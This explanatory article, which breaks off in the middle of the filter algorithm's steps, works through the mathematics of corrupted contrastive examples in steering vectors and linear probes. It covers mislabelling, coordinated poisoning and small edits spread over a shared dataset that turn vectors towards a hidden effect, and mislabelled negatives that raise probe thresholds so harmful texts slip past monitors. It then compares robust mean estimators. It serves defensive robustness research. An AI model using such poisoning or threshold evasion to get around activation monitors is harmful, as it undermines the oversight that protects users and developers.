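# How Corrupted Contrastive Examples Affect Steering Vectors and Linear Probes

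## How contrastive examples become a steering vector or a probe

Steering vectors control large language models through their internal states, and linear probes monitor those states. Both use a direction, a list of numbers that researchers compute from example texts, some of which show a trait, such as flattery or refusal, and some of which do not. Adding the direction to a model's internal state while it writes strengthens or weakens the trait. Measuring how far the internal state already lies along the direction detects the trait with little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a team at Google added such detectors to production deployments of its Gemini models. Once the developer has chosen a model and a place inside it to measure, the direction depends only on the examples, so wrong examples directly affect it.

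### Activations, layers and contrastive pairs

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, often of several thousand numbers, called its activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back in. The running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes it as a shared channel through which the model's components exchange information. Most steering vectors and probes are built from residual stream activations at one layer.

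The linear representation hypothesis is the working assumption that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Under this hypothesis, moving an activation along a concept's direction changes how strongly the concept influences the output, and the activation's extent along that direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues find good support for this with some concepts and clear counterexamples with others. They also warn that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only way, or the whole way, a model represents refusal.

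To find a direction, researchers collect contrastive pairs. Each pair is two texts that are alike except that one has the trait (the positive example) and the other doesn't (the negative example). *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) set out what became the standard method. One pair uses a question about whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. Both texts contain the whole question and both options, and they differ only in the answer letter at the end. The researchers record the activation at that letter. Subtracting one activation from the other largely cancels whatever the two texts share, such as topic, length and phrasing.

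The letter does not cancel, though. Panickssery and colleagues observe that activations in this format always separate by letter, whatever the behaviour. If (A) were the consenting answer in every pair, the resulting direction would partly be a direction for the letter A, even if every label were correct.

### A difference of means by hand

Imagine a model whose activations hold two numbers instead of thousands, and four contrastive pairs.

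| Pair | Positive example | Negative example | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| 2 | (6, 4) | (2, 5) | (4, −1) |
| 3 | (4, 7) | (1, 7) | (3, 0) |
| 4 | (7, 3) | (2, 3) | (5, 0) |

The positive examples average (5.5, 4) and the negative examples average (1.5, 4). Subtracting gives the difference of means, (4, 0). Averaging the last column gives the same answer. The second number varies widely from pair to pair (it might track the topic), but it varies in the same way for positives and negatives, so the subtraction cancels it.

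Used for steering, the vector goes into the model's activations while it generates text:

new activation = old activation + α × steering vector

Here α is the chosen strength. With α = 1, an activation of (2, 6) becomes (6, 6), which resembles the activation of a text with the trait. With α = −1, it becomes (−2, 6), which is further from the trait than any of the negative examples. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. They tried every layer and chose layer 13 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They avoided large values of α, which degrade the text.

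A monitor can use the same vector without changing the model's activations. It takes the dot product of an activation and the vector, multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The positive examples above score 20, 24, 16 and 28, and the negative ones score 4, 8, 4 and 8. A threshold of 12 separates them, so the monitor flags any new text that scores above 12. A linear classifier that detects a property from activations is called a linear probe, or a linear monitor when it is used to watch a model for safety. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) adds a vector to activations to change how a model plays economic games, and takes dot products with the same vector to measure the trait.

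In practice, the scores of positive and negative examples overlap, so choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to spot conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless conversations raised an alarm, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The paper suggests using such probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a model that takes more compute. The AUROC is a common summary measure that doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

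### Other ways to get a direction

Logistic regression trains a classifier by adjusting a set of weights until the weighted sum of an activation's numbers predicts the labels well. The weights then serve as the direction. Another method takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the first principal component of these differences, which is the axis along which they vary most.

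The best direction for detecting a trait may not be the best one for steering it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe a hypothetical case in which a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at a right angle to it. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel interference from the unrelated feature, which helps it classify statements but moves it away from the direction along which truth varies. They tested steering by shifting the activations of false statements along each learned direction and measuring how far the model moved towards treating them as true, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is full confidence. With directions learned from statements about cities in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, logistic regression scored 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77, although the two had similar accuracy as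 classifiers. Marks and Tegmark do recommend a tilt for classifying new data that resemble the training data, and they produce it by correcting the difference of means for the spread of the data.

Im and Li (2025) point out in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that the principal component is undefined if every pair differs by exactly the same vector, because the differences then don't vary, even though that vector is obviously the right answer. The toy data have a similar problem. The four differences spread equally in both directions around their average of (4, 0), so no single direction has the most variance.

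Im and Li also prove that adding the mean of the paired differences to negative activations approximates their positive partners with a smaller average squared error than adding any other single vector. This is a property of averages and holds for any data. But squaring gives great weight to distant points, and a bad example may be one of them. Still, their test results are consistent with the theorem. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, steering with the mean difference produced the intended answer 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a classifier's direction and 64% for the principal component.

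*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, found more mixed results. It tested many methods on 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each. For detection, the difference of means and the trained linear probe were nearly equal, with AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940. For steering, on a scale from 0 to 2, the difference of means scored 0.239, the probe's direction scored 0.098, and simply asking the model in the prompt scored 0.894. The difference of means is therefore the default among directions, but not the strongest way to control a model. It needs no training, and the only setting to tune is the steering strength. Recent work still chooses it, including *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), which adopts it as the simpler and well-supported option.

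The choice of examples can matter a good deal even when the method stays the same. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) used the same method to build vectors from seven safety datasets, none of them deliberately corrupted. They then measured the share of prompts that each vector could switch between refusal and compliance at some strength. On the open model Tülu 3, that share ranged from 73% to 99% across the datasets.

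### Kinds of bad data

An example that represents the intended trait is an inlier, and one that does not is an outlier. The corrupted fraction, written ε, is the share of examples that are wrong, anomalous or planted. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, distinguish three kinds of corruption:

- Random corruption puts junk in place of examples, such as strings of random characters, with no pattern to it.
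- Mislabelling swaps the positive and negative examples of a pair. Each text is a perfectly ordinary member of the dataset, filed on the wrong side.
- Coordinated corruption replaces examples with ones that all represent the same other trait, so that the errors add up.

Another kind of corruption leaves no example obviously wrong. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) studies small wording changes spread over many texts in a shared dataset, which together turn the vector towards a second, hidden effect. The fraction of corrupted examples is a poor measure of this corruption because nearly every text may have changed slightly. For the same reason, a defence that looks for a few strange examples among many sound ones would find none.

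Any of the three kinds of corruption in the list can arise by accident. Models now write and label much of the data. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generate their training texts, then used its ratings to discard ambiguous ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) takes its labels from a language model acting as judge and lists better labels as future work. Random errors by such a judge produce scattered mislabelling, but if it misreads one type of request every time, the errors are all in the same direction and have the same effect as coordinated corruption, even without an attacker. An attacker can deliberately choose the examples that do the most damage for their number and keep them looking normal, so a fraction of corrupted examples that is harmless when it arises by accident may not be harmless in an attack.

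The possible corruptions also depend on where the change happens. Someone who edits a dataset can only create activations that some text produces in the model, and if people will read the dataset, the text has to pass for a real example. Direct edits to the stored activations can put a point anywhere, and mathematical guarantees usually allow for this stronger attacker. Anderson and colleagues use direct edits only as a preliminary test of how steering responds as the vector turns, before they corrupt the examples themselves.

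### Turned or shortened

Corrupted examples can turn a vector and shorten it, as the toy example shows. Cosine similarity measures how far the corrupted vector has turned from the clean one. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Shortening is measured by the projected norm, which is the length of the corrupted vector along the clean vector's direction.

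| Change to the data | Resulting vector | Cosine similarity | Projected norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| Junk in place of pair 3, difference (0, 0) | (3.25, 0) | 1 | 3.25 |
| Pair 3 with its labels swapped | (2.5, 0) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Another trait in place of pair 3, difference (0, 8) | (3.25, 2) | 0.85 | 3.25 |
| Small edits to all pairs, each adding (0, 1) | (4, 1) | 0.97 | 4 |

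These numbers are simplified. In practice, junk examples rarely cancel exactly, and a swapped pair usually changes the vector's direction slightly. The row for another trait shows why total length is a poor guide to how strongly a vector represents the intended trait. That vector's length is about 3.8, close to the original 4, but part of it comes from the other trait.

A shortened vector steers more weakly, but a higher strength can compensate. Multiplying (2.5, 0) by a strength of 1.6 restores the original effect completely, and Anderson and colleagues note that this damage would have almost no effect on a system that tunes the strength automatically. Some methods already partly do this. Wu and colleagues, for example, scale their difference-of-means vectors to length 1, which discards the original length, and choose the strength separately. Changing the strength can't repair a rotated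 vector such as (3.25, 2), because increasing it adds more of the unwanted trait along with the wanted one.

The vector's length also doesn't matter for a probe, as long as its operator resets the threshold after computing the vector. With the shortened vector (2.5, 0), the four positive examples score 12.5, 15, 10 and 17.5, and the negative ones 2.5, 5, 2.5 and 5. The old threshold of 12 now misses the positive example of pair 3, but a new threshold of 7.5 separates the positive examples from the negative ones again. This works because shortening the vector multiplies all scores by the same number, which keeps them in the same order. The AUROC depends only on that order, so it doesn't change.

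Turning the vector changes how texts rank by score. For example, a harmless text with activation (2, 9) scores 8 with the clean vector, well below the 20 of the positive example in pair 1. With the turned vector (3.25, 2), the harmless text scores 24.5 and the positive example scores 20.25, so any threshold low enough to flag the positive example also flags the harmless text.

Resetting a threshold also requires correctly labeled examples, usually negatives. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a study of harmful instructions to robots, the probes' thresholds are meant to allow 1% false alarms. But each threshold is set using only 40 to 47 negatives, too few to allow even one false alarm, so it sits just above the highest-scoring negative. A single harmful text mislabeled as a negative could therefore raise the threshold and let similar texts through, even if the probe's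 direction is unaffected.

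## How far bad examples can move a difference of means

In the toy data, replacing one pair in four with a pair from another trait turned the vector by about 32 degrees. One pair in 800 could do the same only if it lay much further from the others. So the number of bad examples needed depends on how extreme each one can be.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians usually describe an estimate's resistance to bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest corrupted fraction that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. Frank Hampel introduced the term in his 1968 thesis and published a definition in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971). He already had a way to approximate how an estimate responds to a little contamination, and he recalls in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (Hampel, 2005) that he also wanted some indication of how much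 contamination would make the approximation useless. His definition is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the number of examples grows without limit. In 1983 Donoho and Huber gave a simpler version for finite datasets.

*Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defines the finite-sample breakdown point for a dataset of n examples. It is k/n, where k is the smallest number of examples that, if changed to arbitrary values, can move the estimate beyond any limit.

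For a mean, the answer takes two lines. Move the first example, x₁, by a distance t in the direction u, where u is a vector of length 1. The mean becomes

(x₁ + tu + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n = old mean + (t/n)u

so it moves by t/n. To move it by any distance D, choose t = nD. One example is enough, and the breakdown point is 1/n, the lowest possible value. The same holds for a difference of means, because moving one positive activation by t moves the positive average by t/n and leaves the negative average where it was. Collecting more data doesn't help much against this attacker, who only has to move the one example further.

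The median of a list of numbers has a breakdown point of about 1/2. Davies and Gather prove that no estimate can do better if shifting every example by some amount shifts the estimate by the same amount. If someone moves half the examples far away as a block, you can't tell from the data which half is the original. Some estimators keep a high breakdown point in many dimensions, but the ordinary mean does not.

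### Text has limited reach

The proof lets t grow without limit, which greatly overstates what an attacker can do by supplying only text. A model with a limited input length can read only finitely many texts, so its activations at the chosen layer and token have a maximum norm, R.

Any two activations are then at most 2R apart, so changing k of the n positive examples moves their average by at most 2Rk/n, or 2R if all of them change. Taken literally, the definition now implies that the difference of means never breaks down. Davies and Gather similarly note that prior knowledge of the range of possible values can raise a breakdown point to 1. The breakdown point is therefore uninformative for text, and we need to ask instead how far a given fraction of bad examples moves the vector.

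R could still be very large in principle, but measurements on ordinary text suggest that activations at a given layer have fairly similar lengths. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured the activation at the last token of questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answering. They divided each length by its layer's average and found that the standard deviation in four models was between 2.5% and 7.3% of the mean. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared seven models on ten collections of text. It found fairly similar lengths in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but much larger variation in most layers of Gemma models.

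Neither study searched for texts that produce extreme activations, so their numbers apply better to a typical bad example than to the worst one an attacker could find. The numbers also don't show how R compares with the length of the steering vector. That vector is a difference between two averages and may be far shorter than the activations, so a bad example whose activation has ordinary length can still be large compared with it.

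### The shift identity

Suppose that m of n pairs are bad, so that ε = m/n. Let v be the average difference over the sound pairs and w the average difference over the bad ones. The sound pairs contribute (n − m)v to the sum of all differences, and the bad pairs contribute mw. Dividing by n gives the corrupted vector:

v' = (1 − ε)v + εw

This formula is exact. It also holds when only the positive texts are bad, if w is the average bad positive activation minus the average negative activation. In the lecture slides *Robust statistics*, Loh (2023) gives the same formula for a mean under Huber's contamination model, where a share 1 − ε of the data comes from the intended distribution and a share ε from any other distribution.

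The toy example with another trait in place of pair 3 is a quick check. The three sound pairs average (4.33, 0), and the bad pair contributes (0, 8). With ε = 1/4, the formula gives (3.25, 2), as before. (The clean vector v here is the average of the three pairs that remain, so it is slightly longer than the original (4, 0).)

Now let w be at right angles to v. The corrupted vector has a part of length (1 − ε)|v| along the clean direction and a part of length ε|w| across it, where the bars denote length. The angle θ between the corrupted and clean vectors therefore satisfies

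tan θ = ε|w| / ((1 − ε)|v|)

| Corrupted fraction | Turn if w is as long as v | Turn if w is 3 times as long | Turn if w is 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6° | 1.7° | 6° |
| 5% | 3° | 9° | 28° |
| 10% | 6° | 18° | 48° |
| 20% | 14° | 37° | 68° |
| 30% | 23° | 52° | 77° |

At equal lengths, 10% corruption turns the vector by only 6 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.99. This is less than the variation that comes from the choice of uncorrupted examples. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed vectors for 36 behaviours from random subsets of the available pairs and compared them with vectors from all 500. For most behaviours, it took 150 pairs to raise the cosine similarity above 0.95, which is still a turn of 18 degrees. The comparison makes corruption look slightly less harmful than it is, because sampling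 error has no particular direction, while coordinated corruption turns the vector towards another trait and may affect the model's behaviour more.

The right angle is a good assumption when the bad pairs have nothing to do with the trait, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically around 0.016. When Anderson and colleagues edited activations directly, they made 30% of the data outliers and placed them along a random direction, far enough out to turn the vector by a chosen angle. By the formula, a turn of 45 degrees requires w to be 2.3 times as long as v, and a turn of 60 degrees requires it to be 4 times as long.

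Real traits are often not perpendicular. In Anderson and colleagues' study, the vector for coordinating with other AIs had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the one for seeking power and −0.67 with the one for resisting correction. Suppose one of these other traits supplies 30% of the pairs and w is as long as v. Power-seeking pairs would turn the coordination vector by only 11 degrees and leave its projected norm at 94% of the clean length. Pairs about resisting correction, which point partly the opposite way, would turn it by 24 degrees, about the same as a perpendicular trait, but would cut the projected norm to 50%, compared with 70% for a perpendicular trait.

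If w points exactly opposite to v, the two terms cancel when

ε = |v| / (|v| + |w|)

If w and v are equally long, bad pairs must make up half the data to cancel the good ones. If w is ten times as long as v, they need to make up only one eleventh, or about 73 of the 800 pairs that Anderson and colleagues used for training. Aidakhmetov and colleagues used 20 pairs per vector, so two bad pairs with differences that long would more than cancel the other eighteen.

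### How long the bad pairs can be

The result now depends on the ratio of |w| to |v|, and the clean data give some indication of it. Since v is the average of the pair differences, its length equals the average of each difference's length times its cosine similarity with v. If the differences all have about the same length, a single difference is about twice as long as v when the average cosine similarity is 0.5, and about five times as long when it is 0.2.

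This average varies a lot between behaviours. Braun found that the individual differences mostly pointed in roughly the same direction as the vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, but were scattered for the hardest, with some even perpendicular to the vector. When the differences are scattered, v is short, so bad pairs whose differences have ordinary length and point in similar directions can easily outweigh it. Behaviours that are hard to steer even with clean data should therefore also be the easiest to corrupt.

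By this estimate, the middle column of the table is realistic for a scattered dataset. The last column would be unusual because it requires either an average cosine similarity of at most about 0.1 among the sound pairs or bad pairs with unusually long differences. In Anderson and colleagues' experiments, steering mostly withstood 10 to 20% corruption, which is consistent with a ratio closer to 1.

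Because w is also an average, its length depends as much on how closely the bad pairs agree in direction as on their individual lengths. If they point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel and w is short. Anderson and Phillips (2025) similarly point out in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* that one very distant example can move a mean anywhere but is easy to find and remove, whereas a tight cluster of bad examples at the same distance from the mean as the sound ones is harder to deal with.

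In a standard case, every coordinate of the data varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. In d dimensions, nearly every point lies about √d from the mean, which is 64 for 4,096 dimensions. Gathering a tenth of the examples in one spot at that distance moves the mean by about 6.4, even though they are no further out than the other examples. Activations don't follow this distribution, but the same reasoning applies. The deviations of sound examples cancel because they point in many different directions. Clustered examples shift the mean because they all deviate in the same direction.

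### Swapped labels

Swapping the positive and negative examples of a pair reverses the sign of its difference. If the swapped pairs are a random sample, their average difference before the swap is close to v, so afterwards w is close to −v. Putting this into the shift identity gives

v' ≈ (1 − ε)v − εv = (1 − 2ε)v

As more examples are mislabelled, the vector shrinks but keeps its direction. It has 80% of its original length at 10% mislabelling, 40% at 30%, and zero at 50%. Above 50%, it points the opposite way. The dataset is then equivalent to one for the opposite trait with a minority of labels wrong, and no calculation on the examples alone could show which trait its makers intended.

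Junk text shrinks the vector half as fast as mislabelling does. If the junk in the positive and negative sets has about the same average activation, w is close to zero and the vector becomes about (1 − ε)v. Anderson and colleagues' measurements on 800 pairs roughly agree with both formulas. Both types of corruption barely changed the vector's direction, and mislabelling reduced its projected norm much more than junk did.

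How much the direction changes depends on the number of pairs, because the differences in a small random sample of pairs may not average to v. Swapping pair 1 of the toy data, whose difference is (4, 1), gives (2, −0.5). This halves the length along the clean direction, as the formula predicts, but also turns the vector by 14 degrees. In a more realistic case, suppose every difference is twice as long as v and has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it. Swapping a random 20% of the pairs then typically turns the vector by about 5 degrees if there are 800 pairs, and by about 28 degrees if there are 20. Raising the steering strength almost completely repairs the 800-pair vector but only partly repairs the 20-pair one.

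The errors must also be random. If they all fall on one type of request, w is the reversed average for that type, which may point well away from −v. In that case, the vector changes direction no matter how many pairs there are.

### Principal components

The first principal component offers a way to make swaps harmless. For paired differences d₁ to dₙ, the uncentred version is the direction u of length 1 that maximises

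(d₁·u)² + (d₂·u)² + … + (dₙ·u)²

where the dot is the dot product. Swapping a pair turns its d into −d, and squaring removes the sign, so any number of swaps leaves the result unchanged. The method finds an axis but doesn't tell which end of it is positive, since u and −u give the same total. Someone has to settle that separately, for example with a few trusted pairs.

This version returns exactly the right direction when all differences are equal, unlike the centred version that Im and Li criticise, which subtracts the average difference first. It also avoids the centred version's tie on the toy data, because the squared differences add up to 66 along the first coordinate and 2 along the second. Oddly, swapping pair 3 breaks the centred version's tie, because it spreads the differences out along the trait direction.

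The largest component may not be the trait, however. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) stacked the differences between toxic and non-toxic texts, extracted their main directions, and removed these from the model's weights. The first direction of the uncentred differences was numerically equal to the average activation of the non-toxic texts, which reflects common words and punctuation, so they had to remove it before they could isolate toxicity. Their method withstood labelling errors better than training the model on the same preference data. The sign argument explains at least part of this, although swaps slightly change the average that the method removes at the start.

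Immunity to swaps comes at a price, because squaring makes long outliers count for more. Suppose that all sound differences equal v and all bad ones equal w, at right angles to it. The sum of squares is then (1 − ε)n|v|² along v and εn|w|² along w, and the component simply follows the larger one. It jumps from v to w when ε exceeds

|v|² / (|v|² + |w|²)

When the bad differences are as long as the sound ones, this makes the principal component safer than the difference of means. Corrupting 30% of the pairs doesn't turn the component at all, but it turns the difference of means by 23 degrees. When the bad differences are three times as long, the component jumps to the other trait at 10% corruption, which turns the difference of means by only 18 degrees. When they are ten times as long, 8 bad pairs out of 800 are enough to replace the trait completely in the component, but they turn the difference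 of means by only about 6 degrees. The change is less abrupt in real data, where the sound differences vary, but it already appears in the toy data. With (0, 8) in place of pair 3, the squares add up to 57 along the trait and 66 across it, so the component switches entirely to the other trait. The principal component is therefore a reasonable choice if the bad pairs come from careless labelling, but a poor one if someone may have planted a few long examples.

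### Small edits to every example

So far a pair has been either sound or bad. Suppose instead that someone shifts every pair's difference slightly, by a vector no longer than δ. With ε at or near 1, the shift identity remains true but says little, because there are no sound pairs left to compare with. A more useful description is

v' = v + average edit

The average edit can't be longer than δ, and it reaches that length only if all the edits point in the same direction. If that direction is at right angles to v, the vector turns by an angle θ, where tan θ = δ/|v|. Turning it by 23 degrees, the same angle that 30% corruption produces at equal lengths, takes edits of 0.43|v| per pair. An attacker who splits the change evenly between the two texts of a pair has to move each activation by only about 0.21|v|, which is small relative to the activations if they are much longer than v. Random changes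 in wording average out over many pairs, but the average of 20,000 coordinated edits is as long as the average of 20, so more data offers no protection if the attacker can edit all of it.

A breakdown point can't measure this, because edits of limited size never move a vector arbitrarily far. The finite version also counts only how many examples have changed. Hampel's original definition used the Prokhorov distance, which allows for small changes to every example as well as large changes to a few. Two datasets are within a distance ε of each other if you can turn one into the other by moving a fraction ε of the points anywhere and the rest by at most ε. In his 2005 comment, Hampel calls this distance "somewhat awkward" and agrees that statisticians can often do without it, but warns that they must be ready to bring it back when a problem needs it.

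Small changes to a shared steering dataset can redirect the vectors computed from it. Aidakhmetov and colleagues changed only 4 to 6% of the tokens in their texts and still turned the vectors towards a hidden effect. In seven of eight cases, the vectors' length barely changed. This is unsurprising, because a perpendicular shift that turns a vector by 23 degrees lengthens it by only 9%.

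## Robust mean estimators and what they guarantee

A robust mean estimator replaces the plain average and aims to recover the mean of the uncorrupted examples even when some of the data are corrupted. Applying it separately to the positive and negative activations gives a robust difference of means. The strength of its guarantee depends on what an attacker is allowed to change and how widely the uncorrupted examples vary.

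### What the attacker may change, and the error that remains

In Huber's contamination model, the mixture behind the shift identity, the attacker adds examples without seeing the sound data and cannot remove any. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) assumes a stronger attacker, who inspects all n examples and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. For a steering dataset, Huber's attacker is like a contributor to a public collection, and the stronger attacker is like someone who can edit the collection and delete its most informative examples. Both attackers leave most examples untouched, so guarantees against them don't apply to small edits spread over every text.

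More data reduces sampling error but can't remove all the error these attackers cause. Suppose the sound data follow one of two Gaussian distributions (bell curves), both with standard deviation 1, whose means are 0.28 apart. The curves overlap so much that an attacker who controls 10% of the data can add examples that make the two cases look identical. Any estimator then gives the same answer in both cases, so in one of them it is off by at least 0.14, however many examples it has. If the attacker can also remove examples, the same calculation gives 0.25. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) give the general argument in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, where the smallest achievable error is proportional to ε.

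The unavoidable error is larger when uncorrupted data can contain distant points. In an example from Lai and colleagues, the uncorrupted data take only the values −1 and 1, equally often, and an attacker adds points at 1.78 that make up 10% of the final dataset. The same dataset could come from a different distribution with no attacker, in which a tenth of the genuine examples lie at 1.78. The true mean is 0 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, and there is no way to tell from the data which is right.

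The table gives floors for several assumptions about the sound data. It leaves out constant factors and uses natural logarithms. "Sub-Gaussian" means that distant points are no more common than in a Gaussian. "Bounded fourth moments" is a weaker limit on distant points. The last row assumes only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction.

| Assumption about the sound data | Smallest achievable error | With ε = 0.1 and σ = 1 |
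|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | σε | 0.10 |
| Sub-Gaussian, variance σ² in every direction | σε√log(1/ε) | 0.15 |
| Bounded fourth moments | σε^(3/4) | 0.18 |
| Bounded variance only | σ√ε | 0.32 |

None of these floors grows much with the number of dimensions, d. For data with bounded variance and an unlimited number of examples, *Beyond Catoni* (2023) shows that moving from one dimension to d dimensions multiplies the best error by √(2d/(d + 1)), which is always below 1.42. High dimensions do make it hard to find an estimator that comes close to the floor.

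### Why medians fail in high dimensions

The median has two natural extensions to vectors. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples. Both have a breakdown point of about one half, but both can do worse than the plain mean when only a tenth of the data are corrupted.

The earlier case of 4,096 independent coordinates with standard deviation 1 illustrates this. In that case, a tenth of the examples sit in one spot at the ordinary distance of 64 from the mean. If every coordinate of that spot is 1 above its mean, the individual coordinates look ordinary too, since 16% of uncorrupted values are more than 1 above the mean. The next table shows how far this cluster moves each estimate, ignoring sampling error, and what happens when the attacker moves the cluster ten times further out.

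| Estimator | Error with the cluster at distance 64 | Error with the cluster at distance 640 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.4 | 64 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Geometric median | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean, dropping 10% at each end | 8.0 | 13.6 |

The coordinate-wise median moves by 0.14 in each coordinate, which is the best possible in one dimension. But it moves in all 4,096 coordinates at once, for a total shift of 0.14 × √4,096, or 8.9. The size of the shift depends on the choice of axes. If the cluster lay 64 away along a single coordinate, the median would move by only 0.14 in total, so the attacker needs a direction that involves many coordinates to cause a large shift.

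The geometric median fails for a different reason. Every example pulls on it with the same strength, regardless of distance. The sound examples surround it, so their pulls almost cancel, while the cluster's pulls all point the same way. The median has to move a distance of about ε√d before the sound examples' pulls balance the cluster's. Lai and colleagues prove that its error can grow at this rate, and Diakonikolas and Kane give the same rate for the coordinate-wise median.

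Both medians handle the distant cluster as their breakdown point suggests, and their errors stay the same however far away it is. Checking distances from the mean would miss the closer cluster, but checking distances between pairs of examples could find it, since sound examples are about 90 apart and the bad ones coincide. An attacker can evade the pairwise check by scattering the cluster, but this makes the shift smaller. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) point out in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* that bad examples may resemble sound ones in both length and distance to their nearest neighbours, and still together bias the mean.

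### Trimming and block averages

The trimmed mean sorts the data, drops a chosen share from each end and averages the rest. It is hard to improve on in one dimension. Diakonikolas and Kane give its error as a constant times σε√log(1/ε) for sub-Gaussian data and σ√ε for data with bounded variance, and it needs little computation beyond the sort. When it is applied to each coordinate separately, its error has the same √d factor as the median's.

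One could instead compute a trimmed mean along each of a dense set of directions and look for a point that agrees with all of them. This would keep the one-dimensional error, but the number of directions to check grows exponentially with d.

The median of means splits the examples into k blocks, averages each block and takes the coordinate-wise median of the averages. Its purpose is to protect against rare extreme values in honest data, and it needs only a finite covariance (the matrix that records the variance in every direction). *A Fast Spectral Algorithm for Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates* (2019) gives the plain mean's error under this assumption as √(T/(δn)), up to a constant, where T is the total variance over all coordinates and δ is the chance of a larger error. For the median of means, Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*,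 prove a bound of

√((60 + 24 log(1/δ)) T/n)

At a failure chance of one in 1,000, the error bound is 15 times √(T/n), compared with about 32 times √(T/n) for the plain mean. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the data.

Bad examples are a problem for median-of-means because one sufficiently extreme example can spoil a whole block's average. Anderson and Phillips use ten blocks by default. With 80 bad examples among 800, a random split puts about eight in each block, so all ten averages and their median are wrong. Keeping most blocks clean whatever the split would require more than 160 blocks, with four or five examples in each. The estimator would then be close to a coordinate-wise median, which fails against the cluster of bad examples.

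### The Tukey median

The Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that a flat cut through it, in any direction, can leave on one side. A point outside the cloud of data has depth 0, and the centre of a symmetric cloud has a depth of about one half.

It resists the cluster because no point far from the true mean can be as deep as the true mean. With 10% bad data in Huber's model, every cut through the true mean has half the sound examples on each side, so the true mean has a depth of at least 0.45. Suppose we instead cut through a point at distance t from the true mean, at right angles to the line joining the two. The side away from the true mean contains at most all the bad examples and the sound ones that lie more than t out in that direction. For Gaussian data, that share falls below 0.45 once t exceeds 0.28 standard deviations.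 The deepest point is therefore within 0.28 standard deviations of the true mean, wherever the bad examples are and however many dimensions there are.

This estimator is much more accurate than the two medians above but has a lower breakdown point. *When does the Tukey Median work?* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) shows that for symmetric data in three or more dimensions, it breaks down at one third if the attacker can only add examples, and at one quarter if the attacker can also remove them. In the paper's example for one quarter, the data is split equally among the four corners of a square. The attacker moves one corner out of the plane to form a tetrahedron. Every point inside the tetrahedron then has a depth of one quarter, including points as far away as the attacker likes. Without symmetry, the breakdown point can be as low as 1/(d + 1). The breakdown point is of little use for comparing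 estimators at 10% corruption in high dimensions.

Diakonikolas and Kane report that computing the Tukey median is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm does it in a reasonable time for large d. They also report that the known faster methods become less accurate as d grows. They describe a related algorithm with the same accuracy as the Tukey median, but its running time depends on 2^d, which has 1,234 digits when d = 4,096.

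### Filtering by variance

In 2016, two groups independently found estimators that are both fast and accurate in high dimensions. Lai, Rao and Vempala developed one, and *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* introduced the other, the filter. Both methods rely on the fact that bad examples can't move the mean much without also increasing the variance.

If a fraction ε of the data moves the mean by s in some direction, those examples must on average lie s/ε out in that direction, which adds about ε(s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance along it. The cluster that moves the mean by 6.4 therefore adds roughly 400 to a variance that should be 1, so the direction looks abnormal even though no single example does.

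The filter uses this in a loop:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining examples.
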